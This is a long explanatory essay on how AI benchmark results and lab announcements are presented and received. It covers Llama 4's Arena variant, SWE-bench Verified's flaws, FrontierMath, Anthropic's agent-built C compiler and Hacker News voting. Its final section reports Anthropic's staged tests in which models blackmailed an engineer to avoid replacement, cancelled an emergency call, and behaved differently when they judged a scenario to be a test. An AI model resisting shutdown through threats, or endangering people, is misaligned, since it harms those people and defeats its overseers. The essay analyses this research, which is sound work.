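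In the launch text, which Willison reproduced, Meta said Llama 4 Maverick had "a best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and supported this with a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that developers could download. The rating put the experimental version second in the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

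Two days after the release, the Arena's operators, LMArena, said publicly that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the experimental version to please human voters. The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes this and the reply from Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". The Arena also released more than 2,000 of the model's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), these showed that voters had been rewarding longer answers with more formatting and a lot of emoticons.

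The Arena then tested the version that people could download. That version came 32nd, according to a user's April 11 post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, and ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In Meta's defense, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labeled this one "Experimental", a word the launch text also included. Even so, Meta overclaimed by promoting one model with the cost and performance of another. A developer would have needed to know a good deal about the Arena to realize that the "experimental chat version" was not the model available for download. The correction was quick, with a public rebuke within two days and a proper ranking within about a week.

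### Testing many models and publishing one

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena's problems went well beyond Maverick. They analyzed about two million contests and found that some companies were privately testing many unreleased models there and publishing the score of only one. Meta had tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 launch, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had tested 10. They found no private variants from academic labs.

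Private testing can raise a published score because every rating contains some luck. If a lab submits several versions and keeps the one with the highest rating, it will tend to pick one that was lucky as well as good. The researchers note that the highest of two or more estimated ratings will, on average, exceed the rating expected for any single version, as long as the estimates vary.

To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both good candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

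The dispute is mostly about how large the advantage is. The researchers estimated it with a simulation but described the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that these numbers depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It also said that the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error, that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, and that any company could use it.

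Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. They say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in too few contests. The Arena, which has its own interest in people trusting its leaderboard, replied that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

The Arena has the better argument about luck. New votes do correct a lucky rating, and if two copies of a model get different ratings by chance, that is a reason to collect more votes. The researchers were making the same point about chance, though, so citing the margin of error doesn't rebut them. More votes also won't correct for a lab picking the variant that best suits the Arena's voters. The experimental Maverick may well have deserved its 1417, in the sense that voters did prefer its chatty answers.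 The Arena described this kind of selection as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, which is fair if the company then releases the model it picked.

Willison was disappointed that the Arena hadn't addressed cherry-picking. In its first response, the Arena had said it published scores only for the model a company released publicly, but it had listed the experimental Maverick a few weeks earlier. Nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows how the other private variants scored, so the researchers, who could only count them, can't show that Meta published the best of 27.

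The Arena changed its rules in May. Under the new policy (LMArena, 2025), if a company tested more than 10 models in parallel before release, the released model's score is provisional until it has received 2,000 new votes. The policy also states that everyone may test several variants in private. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three variants at a time, and for the publication of every score. The Arena adopted neither, so readers still can't tell from a rating how many other models the company tried.

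### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

Sometimes the benchmark itself is flawed, which makes every lab's score less reliable. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after experienced programmers had removed bad problems from an older version. Labs came to report their scores on it routinely in launch posts.

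In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other labs to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly in the hidden tests. One problem can be solved only by creating a function named "get_annotation", because the tests require that name, though the description never mentions it. Another problem's description covers only one fault, but its tests check that three have been fixed.

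That comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If all of them were impossible, a perfect programmer with no inside information would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The remaining differences between models were therefore close to meaningless, even though the labs reported them precisely.

Some models had prior information about the problems. The problems and their solutions are on the public internet, where labs gather training data. OpenAI used one of its models to test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material. All three could reproduce details of the original solutions, and Gemini could do so when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced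 a feature that the tests required but the problem didn't mention.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests its rivals report, but here it was criticizing a benchmark it had built and showing that its own model, like the others, had memorized material from it. Epoch AI has since marked the benchmark "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*, after previously estimating that only 5–10% of the problems contained errors. Epoch also found that scores rose significantly in February 2026 when it improved the software and raised the limits it used to run the models, so earlier scores had partly reflected Epoch's own setup.

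### What became of FrontierMath

FrontierMath had errors too. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version from June fixed 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. o3's scores of 25% and 10% both came from a test with many faulty problems. The true scores may have been somewhat higher, because a wrong answer key usually causes a correct answer to be marked wrong.

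By then it hardly mattered for o3, because newer models scored far higher. Epoch measured 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the main set. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected problems of Tier 4, the hardest group, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, the equivalent of missing one problem. That month it also solved the last unsolved problem, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Models had gone from scoring under 2% on FrontierMath to finishing Tier 4 in 21 months.

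Epoch has since built a harder test with Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who corrected OpenAI about the ten Erdős problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. Each model gets $300 per problem, works without human help and has to prove its answer in Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the four other models scored 0%. Because the list of problems is fixed in advance, failures are counted too. Adamczewski and Bloom found that companies' announcements of solved problems leave failures out, giving "a numerator without a denominator". GPT-6 Astra has 98% on one FrontierMath test and 3% on another, so either number would be misleading without the name of the test.

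### Five questions to ask of a score

OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised that 98% along with 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of puzzles from ARC Prize. A reader can ask the same questions about these scores as about o3's or Maverick's.

- Which version of the model earned the score? It should be one that customers can use, at a setting they can afford. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one run of the test cost $26,000.

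- What were the test conditions? That $26,000 run gave 62.7%, not 99.9%. ARC Prize used its standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It recorded the 99.9% with a different setup, a "Provider Adapter", as EconoTimes reported in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Both scores are real, and OpenAI put the higher one in its announcement.

- What is the lab comparing it with? To rank Astra against other models, a reader should use the 62.7% and look for rivals' scores with the same standard software. The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do with a setup that suits it.

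- Who paid for the test, and who has seen the answers? OpenAI funded FrontierMath and still has exclusive access to part of it. In this case there is some reassurance in Fable 5's 88%, because Anthropic reached it without that access.

- What did the lab leave out? It could be other benchmarks, failed attempts or private variants. EconoTimes noticed that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of professional work. OpenAI had held up GDPval in February, when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified, as an example of the careful testing that the field needed. There may be an innocent reason, such as the cost of having experts grade the answers, but a reader would notice the gap only by comparing the launch post with what OpenAI had published before.

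## A post about an AI-built compiler and how votes work on Hacker News

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic published a feature post about a C compiler that a team of its AI agents had written. Outsiders could check this post better than most because Anthropic released the compiler's source code with it. The post was popular on Hacker News, a site where programmers submit links and vote on them.

### What Anthropic said about the compiler

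A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers wrote much of the world's basic software in the language C, including the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. They usually compile the kernel with GCC, a free compiler that thousands of people have worked on since 1987.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's newest model, write a C compiler from scratch. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust code. The headline claim was that the compiler "can build Linux 6.9 on x86, ARM, and RISC-V", three processor families. It could also compile the database SQLite and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

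The fees for using the model came to just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. That figure leaves out Carlini's own time and whatever Anthropic had spent on earlier attempts. Carlini had set the same project for every model in the Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Carlini reported these failures in the post, so readers could tell that the success was new and close to the limit of what the models could do.

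Each agent worked in a loop, claiming a task by writing a small text file, doing the work, merging its changes with everyone else's and starting again. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix, but compiling the Linux kernel is one big task, and all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's repairs. Carlini got around this by using GCC as a trusted reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had compiled, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those files with GCC instead.

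Anthropic summed up the project by saying it had set Opus the task "and then (mostly) walked away". Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but that summary gives little sense of how much work he put into the tests and feedback that let the agents carry on alone. He also kept designing new tests for the mistakes they made. The project started with a complete specification, decades of ready-made tests and a finished product to compare against, which few software projects have.

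Carlini also listed the compiler's limits:

- On x86 processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's version took more than 60, so the compiler "simply cheats here and calls out to GCC".
- The assembler, which turns a compiler's output into machine code, and the linker, which joins the pieces into one program, were unfinished and "still somewhat buggy". Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video.
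- The compiler could build many projects but not all, and couldn't yet replace a real one.
- The programs it produced were slow. With every optimization turned on, they were less efficient than GCC's with every optimization turned off.
- The Rust code was reasonable but nowhere near an expert's.

Carlini is open about everything on that list, but it comes late in a long post, well after the claim about Linux. Someone who read only the opening would have thought the compiler could build an x86 kernel by itself. The post is also a little inconsistent. Carlini says the compiler can do everything "completely by itself" for ARM and RISC-V, shortly after saying it lacks a finished assembler and linker.

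### How the post did on Hacker News

modeless, a Hacker News user, submitted the post under the title *We tasked Opus 4.6 using agent teams to build a C Compiler*. The thread had 276 points on its first evening and 536 points after 16 hours. Within two days it had reached 706 points and 680 comments. The title said only that Anthropic had given Opus a task, so anyone who read no further learned nothing about whether it had worked.

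People who opened the thread saw the caveats almost immediately. The top commenter quoted Carlini's admission about slow code, said it was still unclear whether the output was correct, and called the work "a really cool project". This user, ndesaulniers, had spent nearly a decade at Google getting Clang, another compiler, to build the Linux kernel. Another user, shakna, called the post misrepresentation because the compiler sometimes needs a different C compiler. Philpax replied that it needs one only for a tiny part of the x86 kernel and can compile other software on its own. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) also promised "key caveats" in its opening paragraph.

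The users also argued about whether $20,000 was cheap. One asked what people would charge for 100,000 lines of code. A contractor, lelanthran, answered that four weeks and $20,000 would be enough for an unoptimized C compiler of about 15,000 lines, which makes the 100,000 lines look more like padding than an achievement. Others thought this was naive because the kernel relies on GCC's additions to C.

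Some history supported them. Regehr (2026), in *claude c compiler*, quotes the programmer George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on software for reading C and was still fixing bugs in it a year later. But lelanthran was right that lines of code are a poor measure of value, especially when the author is a model that can keep producing them indefinitely.

### Whether it could build Linux

Three days after the announcement, harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reported an attempt to build the x86 version of the Linux kernel. Claude's C Compiler (CCC) compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then produced 40,784 errors and no kernel. The post concluded that the claim about Linux "needs a footnote".

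The tester let GCC handle the 16-bit startup code and the files written in assembly language, but apparently used Claude's assembler for everything else, whereas Carlini's demonstration had used GCC's. The errors may therefore have come from Claude's assembler, which Carlini had already described as buggy. A user in the Hacker News thread also built the RISC-V kernel successfully but got errors on x86, some of them apparently from the assembler. So the claim has some outside confirmation for RISC-V, but on x86 the compiler seems to need more help from GCC than the post's opening suggests.

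The compiler also had a simpler problem. The example in its instructions, a program that prints "Hello world", didn't compile on a fresh installation of two common versions of Linux, because the compiler was looking for two standard files in the wrong places. This was the first complaint on the project's page, and it got 288 thumbs-up and more than 200 comments, some from people joking that their jobs were safe. The bug was embarrassing but shallow, and it is weak evidence of whether the compiler can handle difficult code.

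### How slow its programs were

Testers agreed that programs built with the compiler ran slowly, but their measurements of how slowly varied widely. A test on harshanu.space timed a set of 42 database operations in SQLite. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* timed a small program that simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, an April Fools' article with real measurements, ran eight programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard processor test.

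| Test | Compared with | Result for Claude's compiler |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite, all 42 operations | GCC, optimization off | 737 times slower |
| SQLite, leaving out the slowest operation | GCC, optimization off | About 12 times slower |
| Eight SPEC programs | GCC | Performance more than 70% lower on average |
| Turing machine simulator | GCC, optimization on | 2.76 times slower |
| Turing machine simulator | GCC, optimization off | 12% faster |

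The 737-fold slowdown is the kind of headline number that labs get criticized for. The whole SQLite test took two hours and six minutes with Claude's compiler and 10.3 seconds with GCC. But a single operation accounted for 7,432 seconds, or about 98% of the longer run. GCC's version did it in 0.047 seconds, a 158,129-fold difference. Without that operation, Claude's version takes roughly two minutes and GCC's takes ten seconds.

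harshanu.space's explanation for the extreme case doesn't work. It says that each step ran about four times slower because the program kept moving values in and out of memory, that a bloated program added a further factor of two or three, and that this compounded over a billion steps. But if every step takes 12 times as long, a billion steps also take 12 times as long. And GCC's version can't have gone through a billion steps in 0.047 seconds, because that would be more than 20 billion a second, several times faster than a processor core ticks. It must have taken a shortcut that the other version missed. That points to a bug in the compiler, and one that happened not to affect the answers, since both versions of SQLite returned the same results.

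Carlini had said that GCC's programs were more efficient even with optimization off. Gnanasekaran's result is a small surprise because the AI-built compiler did better on this program than Carlini had suggested.

### Whether its programs were correct

Silently producing wrong programs is a more dangerous fault in a compiler than producing slow ones. Regehr is a computer scientist whose research group built two tools, Csmith and YARPGen, for finding such errors. The tools generate random C programs and check whether the compiled versions behave as they should. Somebody had already run them on Claude's compiler, which miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

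That's a poor result compared with the 99% pass rate in Anthropic's post. The agents had spent two weeks working on the standard test suites and fixing whatever failed, so their score there was bound to be high, but the random programs were new to them. FrontierMath had a similar split between problems whose solutions OpenAI had and problems held back from it, though here the gap was obvious.

Regehr then tried to find out how extensive the compiler's errors were. Each time YARPGen exposed an error, he cut the test program down to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, he ran each tool overnight, about 200,000 tests apiece, and found no more errors. The remaining error rate on the kinds of programs these tools generate is therefore probably below one in 60,000.

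Chris Lattner, who created Clang, reviewed the code of Claude's compiler in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called the project "real progress, a milestone for the industry" and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But he thought several design choices were there to pass tests, and he predicted the compiler wouldn't cope well with code outside its test suite. Regehr also thought the compiler might be hopelessly specialized for its tests, but if it were, 11 small repairs shouldn't have been enough. Regehr's experiment is better evidence than a reading of the code for the part of C that the random programs cover, though Lattner could still be right about the rest of the language.

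Regehr described the 11 bugs as the mistakes of someone who hadn't read the C standard carefully, and thought that people who work on professional compilers wouldn't find this one useful even as a prototype. But he also thought that a lot of programmers couldn't write one as good in six months.

### Whether it was a "clean-room" job

The weakest claim in the post is that this was a "clean-room implementation", which Carlini supported by saying that Claude had no internet access. Programmers normally use the term for a copy made by people who have never seen the original's code, usually to avoid copyright trouble. But Lattner writes that Claude's training data clearly included the code of GCC and of LLVM, the project that Clang belongs to, and that Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". He sees nothing wrong with learning from earlier compilers, as he did himself,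 but he also mentions reports that Claude closely reproduced existing files, which a clean room is supposed to prevent.

A reader who knew the term "clean-room" could easily have taken it to mean that Claude worked out how to build a compiler independently. Lattner found nothing novel in the design. He was impressed that an AI had kept a large system coherent while building it, an achievement that doesn't depend on the clean-room claim.

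### How Hacker News ranks posts

The votes on Hacker News determine who sees a post as well as how popular it looks. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the formula that the site used to order its main list at the time:

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

The penalties lower the scores of certain posts, such as those the site considers lightweight or controversial. Hacker News doesn't publish the details, but Stoddard says the penalties usually make little difference. The site may have changed the formula since.

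Because the power on age is much larger than the power on votes, new posts have a big advantage. Suppose one post has 41 votes after 2 hours and another has 201 votes after 8 hours, and neither has a penalty. The newer one scores 40^0.8 / 4^1.8, or about 1.58. The older one scores 200^0.8 / 10^1.8, or about 1.10, so it ranks lower despite having nearly five times as many votes. To keep level with the newer post, an older one would need the following:

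| Age of post | Votes needed to match 41 votes at 2 hours |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | About 100 |
| 8 hours | About 315 |
| 16 hours | About 1,180 |
| 24 hours | About 2,700 |

By this formula, the compiler post's 536 points after 16 hours gave it a score of about 0.84. A two-hour-old post with 20 votes would have ranked above it. Almost every post therefore drops off the front page within a day or so. A correction that takes three weeks, as Regehr's careful tests did, has to be posted separately and attract its own votes. A quick reply has a better chance of getting them. Someone submitted harshanu.space's test three days after the original post, and it had 124 points within two hours.

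### How much depends on the first few votes

A position effect is the extra votes a post gets because of its place on a page. It's hard to measure because good posts also tend to rank higher. To separate position from quality, Stoddard took two weeks of data from 2014 and selected the posts that had entered the main list within 30 minutes of submission, with exactly 3 votes. These posts had done equally well so far, so whether one appeared on the first page or the second depended mostly on what else was on the list.

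The posts that entered on page one ended with a median of 35 votes, against 5 for those that entered on page two and 4 for page three. Few people look at the second page, so the posts there had little chance to collect votes. Stoddard's data can't rule out every other difference between the groups, but allowing for the day and time of submission left an advantage of 57 votes on average. (The average is higher than the median because a few posts did extremely well.)

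Only 1,500 of the roughly 5,000 posts submitted during the two weeks reached the main list. A lab can benefit from this without cheating. If a company has many employees and admirers who read Hacker News, its post may get its first few votes within minutes, while an equally good post by an unknown author goes unnoticed. Stoddard didn't study who wrote the posts, so we can't tell from his data how often this happens.

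In the MusicLab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested what happens when people can see what others have chosen. Stoddard describes how visitors to a website could listen to unknown songs and download them. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine versions of the site. In eight, visitors saw how many times others in their version had downloaded each song, with the most popular songs at the top. In the ninth, the songs were in random order and the counts were hidden. The same song could be a hit in one version and a flop in another, and popularity was fairly predictable only for the best and worst songs.

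MusicLab measured the effect of a song's position together with herding, which is voting for something because others already have. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor isolated herding in a 2013 trial on 101,281 comments on a social news site. They randomly gave each new comment one upvote, one downvote or no vote. The upvote raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. The downvote had no such lasting effect, because other readers corrected it.

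If posts work like those comments, a small undeserved boost will tend to last longer than the effect of a small undeserved attack, which would help anyone with something to promote. But the trial tested comments rather than links, and the size of the herding effect varied by topic. A 25% gain is also small compared with the difference between 5 votes and 35, so for a new post on Hacker News, getting onto the first page probably matters more than looking popular.

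### Whether good posts win anyway

Stoddard's main finding was that the ranking on Hacker News isn't mostly luck, despite what these experiments might suggest. He recorded each post's position and votes every ten minutes, so he could see how the same post did in different places. In his basic model, the expected number of votes in ten minutes is e^(p + q), where p depends on the position and q on the post. He then added terms for the post's age and displayed score. With these included, q is an estimate of how many votes the post would get if everybody saw every post equally often.

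Stoddard tested the method on MusicLab, where the ninth version of the site showed how popular the songs were without outside influence. The model's estimates of relative downloads, based only on the other eight versions, were about right. On Hacker News, the correlation between a post's estimated quality and its final score was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both ranked the posts identically. The correlation was 0.57 for MusicLab and ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 for the five sections of Reddit he studied. Mediocre posts rarely became the most popular.

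This result leaves out the posts that nobody noticed. The model estimates quality from votes, so it can't assess the thousands of posts that disappeared immediately, and Stoddard thinks some of them were probably good. Among posts that got enough attention, the better ones tended to get more votes, but luck played a much larger part in which posts got that attention.

Stoddard uses "quality" to mean how much voters like a post when they see it. An exciting overclaim from a lab could therefore score much higher than a dull but accurate correction. The 0.80 figure is good evidence that votes reflect what Hacker News readers want to read, but it is not evidence about whether what they read is true.

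A 2025 analysis of Hacker News found that negative posts scored higher, and the quick success of harshanu.space's test fits with that. So a lab may benefit from its fame, but its critics may have an advantage too. By contrast, positive comments outnumbered negative ones in *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to classify 4,476 comments on posts about AI software. Most comments were neutral. The posts were mostly about small projects that anyone could download and try, which people may greet more warmly than an announcement from a large company.

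### What a popular post is worth

AI terms appeared in 3.5% of sampled Hacker News titles in 2022 and 24.8% by May 2026. The later figure includes complaints, research papers and amateur projects as well as the labs' own writing, so it doesn't measure how much of the site is promotion.

In *Launch-Day Diffusion*, Kraishan (2025) followed 138 AI projects on GitHub, where programmers share code and give stars to projects they like. The projects gained an average of 121 stars in the first day after a post about them appeared on Hacker News, and 289 in the first week. The typical project gained far fewer, because a few big successes pulled up the average. Projects posted in the afternoon, London time, gained about 200 more stars than those posted at the worst hours.

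Kraishan didn't compare these projects with similar ones that nobody posted to Hacker News, so some of the stars may have come from other publicity on the same day. But the counts were flat until the post and then jumped, so Hacker News probably contributed. Starring a project takes only a click, and someone who does it may never use the software or believe its makers' claims.

Because Hacker News can bring a project so much attention, people use it to promote their own work. Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues matched the names of people who posted AI projects with the names of the projects' contributors, and found that at least 19% of the developers had promoted their own. The true share is probably higher, since many people post under a different name from the one they use as contributors. Hacker News allows this and has a standard label, "Show HN", for posts about something the poster made,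 so readers can see who is promoting the project and why.

### The dispute over a suspected planted post

Astroturfing is promotion by an interested party disguised as the view of ordinary users. In early March 2026, a user called shannoncc wrote a short message on Hacker News about being 60, ready to retire, and suddenly staying up past midnight to program with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It had 149 points after three hours. In *The 60-Year-Old Developer Who Broke Hacker News*, Hou put the eventual total at 1,058, about 350 more than the last count for the compiler post. Hou also said the account had been 17 hours old.

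overgard, in *Ask HN*, wrote that many posts and comments about AI "seem like industry plants" and gave this one as an example. The user was new, the name ended in "cc", which could stand for Claude Code, and a stranger enjoying a product didn't seem worth 800 points. overgard was careful to add that people could be sincerely excited about AI and that disagreeing with someone didn't make them a plant.

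The accusation then became less accurate as it spread, much as the labs' claims do. overgard had paraphrased the post's title from memory as "I love coding at 60 now because of Claude Code!", which sounds like an advertisement. *Hacker News Debates Whether AI Enthusiasm Posts Are Astroturfing*, an article on a site that reviews AI tools, gave the paraphrase as the real title. The actual title of *Tell HN* said Claude Code had "re-ignited a passion", which is still enthusiastic but sounds more like a person. The article said its writers had noticed the same pattern elsewhere but gave no evidence that anyone had planted this post or any other.

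The evidence that shannoncc was a plant is weak. People often open an account because they finally have something to say, so a new account is also consistent with a genuine newcomer. The "cc" at the end of the username could be initials. The high score isn't very suspicious either. A post that reaches the front page early can collect hundreds of honest votes, and this one evidently expressed something many older programmers felt. One of the first replies came from a 50-year-old who had given up coding years before.

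Still, a company planting a post would try to make it look like this one, so the post's natural tone doesn't clear shannoncc. Better evidence would have to come from outside the text. The claims that the author was hired and that the votes were bought also need to be tested separately, because either could be true without the other.

The public sees only the vote total, but Hacker News's moderators could test the votes by looking at which accounts cast them and when. A thousand votes from long-standing members with varied interests would look very different from a burst of early votes by new accounts, or by accounts that regularly vote together. Early votes matter most because a few can be enough to get a post onto the first page.

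Showing that the post was marketing would require evidence linking its author to Anthropic or a marketing agency, such as a payment, a shared network address or an admission by someone involved. Proof that the author is a real person with a long career in the old Microsoft tools the post mentions would be strong evidence against this, but it wouldn't quite settle the matter, because companies can pay real customers for praise.

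In its guidelines, Hacker News asks users not to insinuate astroturfing in public, on the grounds that such claims are usually mistaken, and to email the moderators instead so they can check the data. That's sensible if the moderators are good at catching cheats, but outsiders have to trust them. Without that data, the fair conclusion is that nobody has shown the post to be planted.

### How voting differs on LessWrong

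On Hacker News, everyone's vote on a post counts the same. LessWrong, the forum where the 2022 post on safetywashing appeared, gives more weight to votes from members whose own writing has earned a lot of votes. Members can also cast a strong vote, which counts several times as much from an established member as from a newcomer. Readers there vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it.

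This makes it harder to push up a post with many new accounts. It also gives a small number of established members a lot of influence, and some of them work at AI labs. If they liked their colleagues' posts, those posts could rise quickly without anyone breaking a rule. But the established members also include some of the labs' harshest critics, whose votes also count heavily.

Nobody appears to have published data showing that LessWrong's voting favors posts from labs. A good test would be to show readers the same post with and without the author's employer and compare the votes. A high average score for lab posts wouldn't be enough, because lab researchers often have interesting results that nobody else could have produced.

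## How Anthropic's blackmail experiment became headlines

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that in a staged test its newest model, Claude Opus 4, had threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. This was much less flattering than most of the claims examined so far. Anthropic described the test in three short paragraphs of a system card about 120 pages long, and within a day or so it made headlines in Britain and the United States.

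### The test in the system card

Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic reported that it did this in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Claude's values, and more often when they implied that the values differed.

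Anthropic explained the high rate in the same passage. Claude strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the researchers wrote a scenario that left it only blackmail or accepting its replacement. Elsewhere in the card, they called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. They did not believe their findings amounted to "a major new risk".

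Claude resorted to blackmail in 84% of the runs of one scenario, which the researchers had designed to produce blackmail. The behavior was still called "rare" because that word refers to Claude's behavior across the whole assessment. A reader who hears only the 84% could easily take it as a forecast of what Claude will do when somebody tries to switch it off.

### Sixteen models and one affair

In June, Anthropic published a much longer account, *Agentic Misalignment*, which extended the test to 16 models from several companies. Each model played "Alex", which handled email for a fictional firm, Summit Bridge, and could send messages without approval. The emails revealed that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to have Alex wiped and was hiding an affair.

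In some versions of the experiment, the researchers gave Alex a goal, usually to serve American interests, while the company was turning towards a global outlook. In others, they gave it no goal and wrote in the emails that its replacement would have the same priorities. They ran each version 100 times per model and used another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to help classify the results.

| Model | Blackmail rate with a goal conflict and a threat of replacement | Blackmail rate with the threat alone |
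|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
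| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

In a control version with neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone.

The post opens with a chart of only five models, whose blackmail rates range from 79% to 96%. Anthropic pointed readers to the full chart further down, where four models are at 15% or below. Someone who stopped at the first chart would have thought the models were much more alike than they were.

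Anthropic also tried a scenario in which the executive was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. Seven of the ten models tested canceled it in more than half of their runs. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived".

The researchers stated several other limits:

- Everything happened in a simulation, and they knew of no case in real use.
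- They had closed off the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him.
- They had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave more often. Different prompts might have brought out worse behavior in other companies' models.
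- They had put the important facts close together, which may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect. (Chekhov advised playwrights that a gun on the wall in the first act must go off later.) The affair may have looked like something Alex was supposed to use.

Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4 behaved differently when it thought the situation was real, by adding a note that asked it to work out first whether it was in a test. In 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real 21.4% of the time, and it used blackmail in 55.1% of those runs. It wrote that it was in a test 64.8% of the time, and used blackmail in 6.5% of those. Anthropic suggested that tests might therefore understate the danger, but warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior.

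On a more reassuring reading of the same figures, raising the question of a test seems to have prevented most of the blackmail. Even if Opus 4 had blackmailed in every run where it gave no verdict, the overall rate would have been just under 30%, compared with 86% or more without the note.

### Which caveats survived

The first headlines didn't mention a test. They included the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). The articles were more carefully worded. Axios explained that the emails were fictional, and the BBC quoted the phrase "rare and difficult to elicit". Fortune (2025) left "fictional" out of its headline but included it in the summary just below.

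After the June post, Fortune put "up to 96%" in a headline. The figure was accurate, but it was the top of a range that went as low as 0%. The article kept the most important caveat, quoting the researchers' admission that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm".

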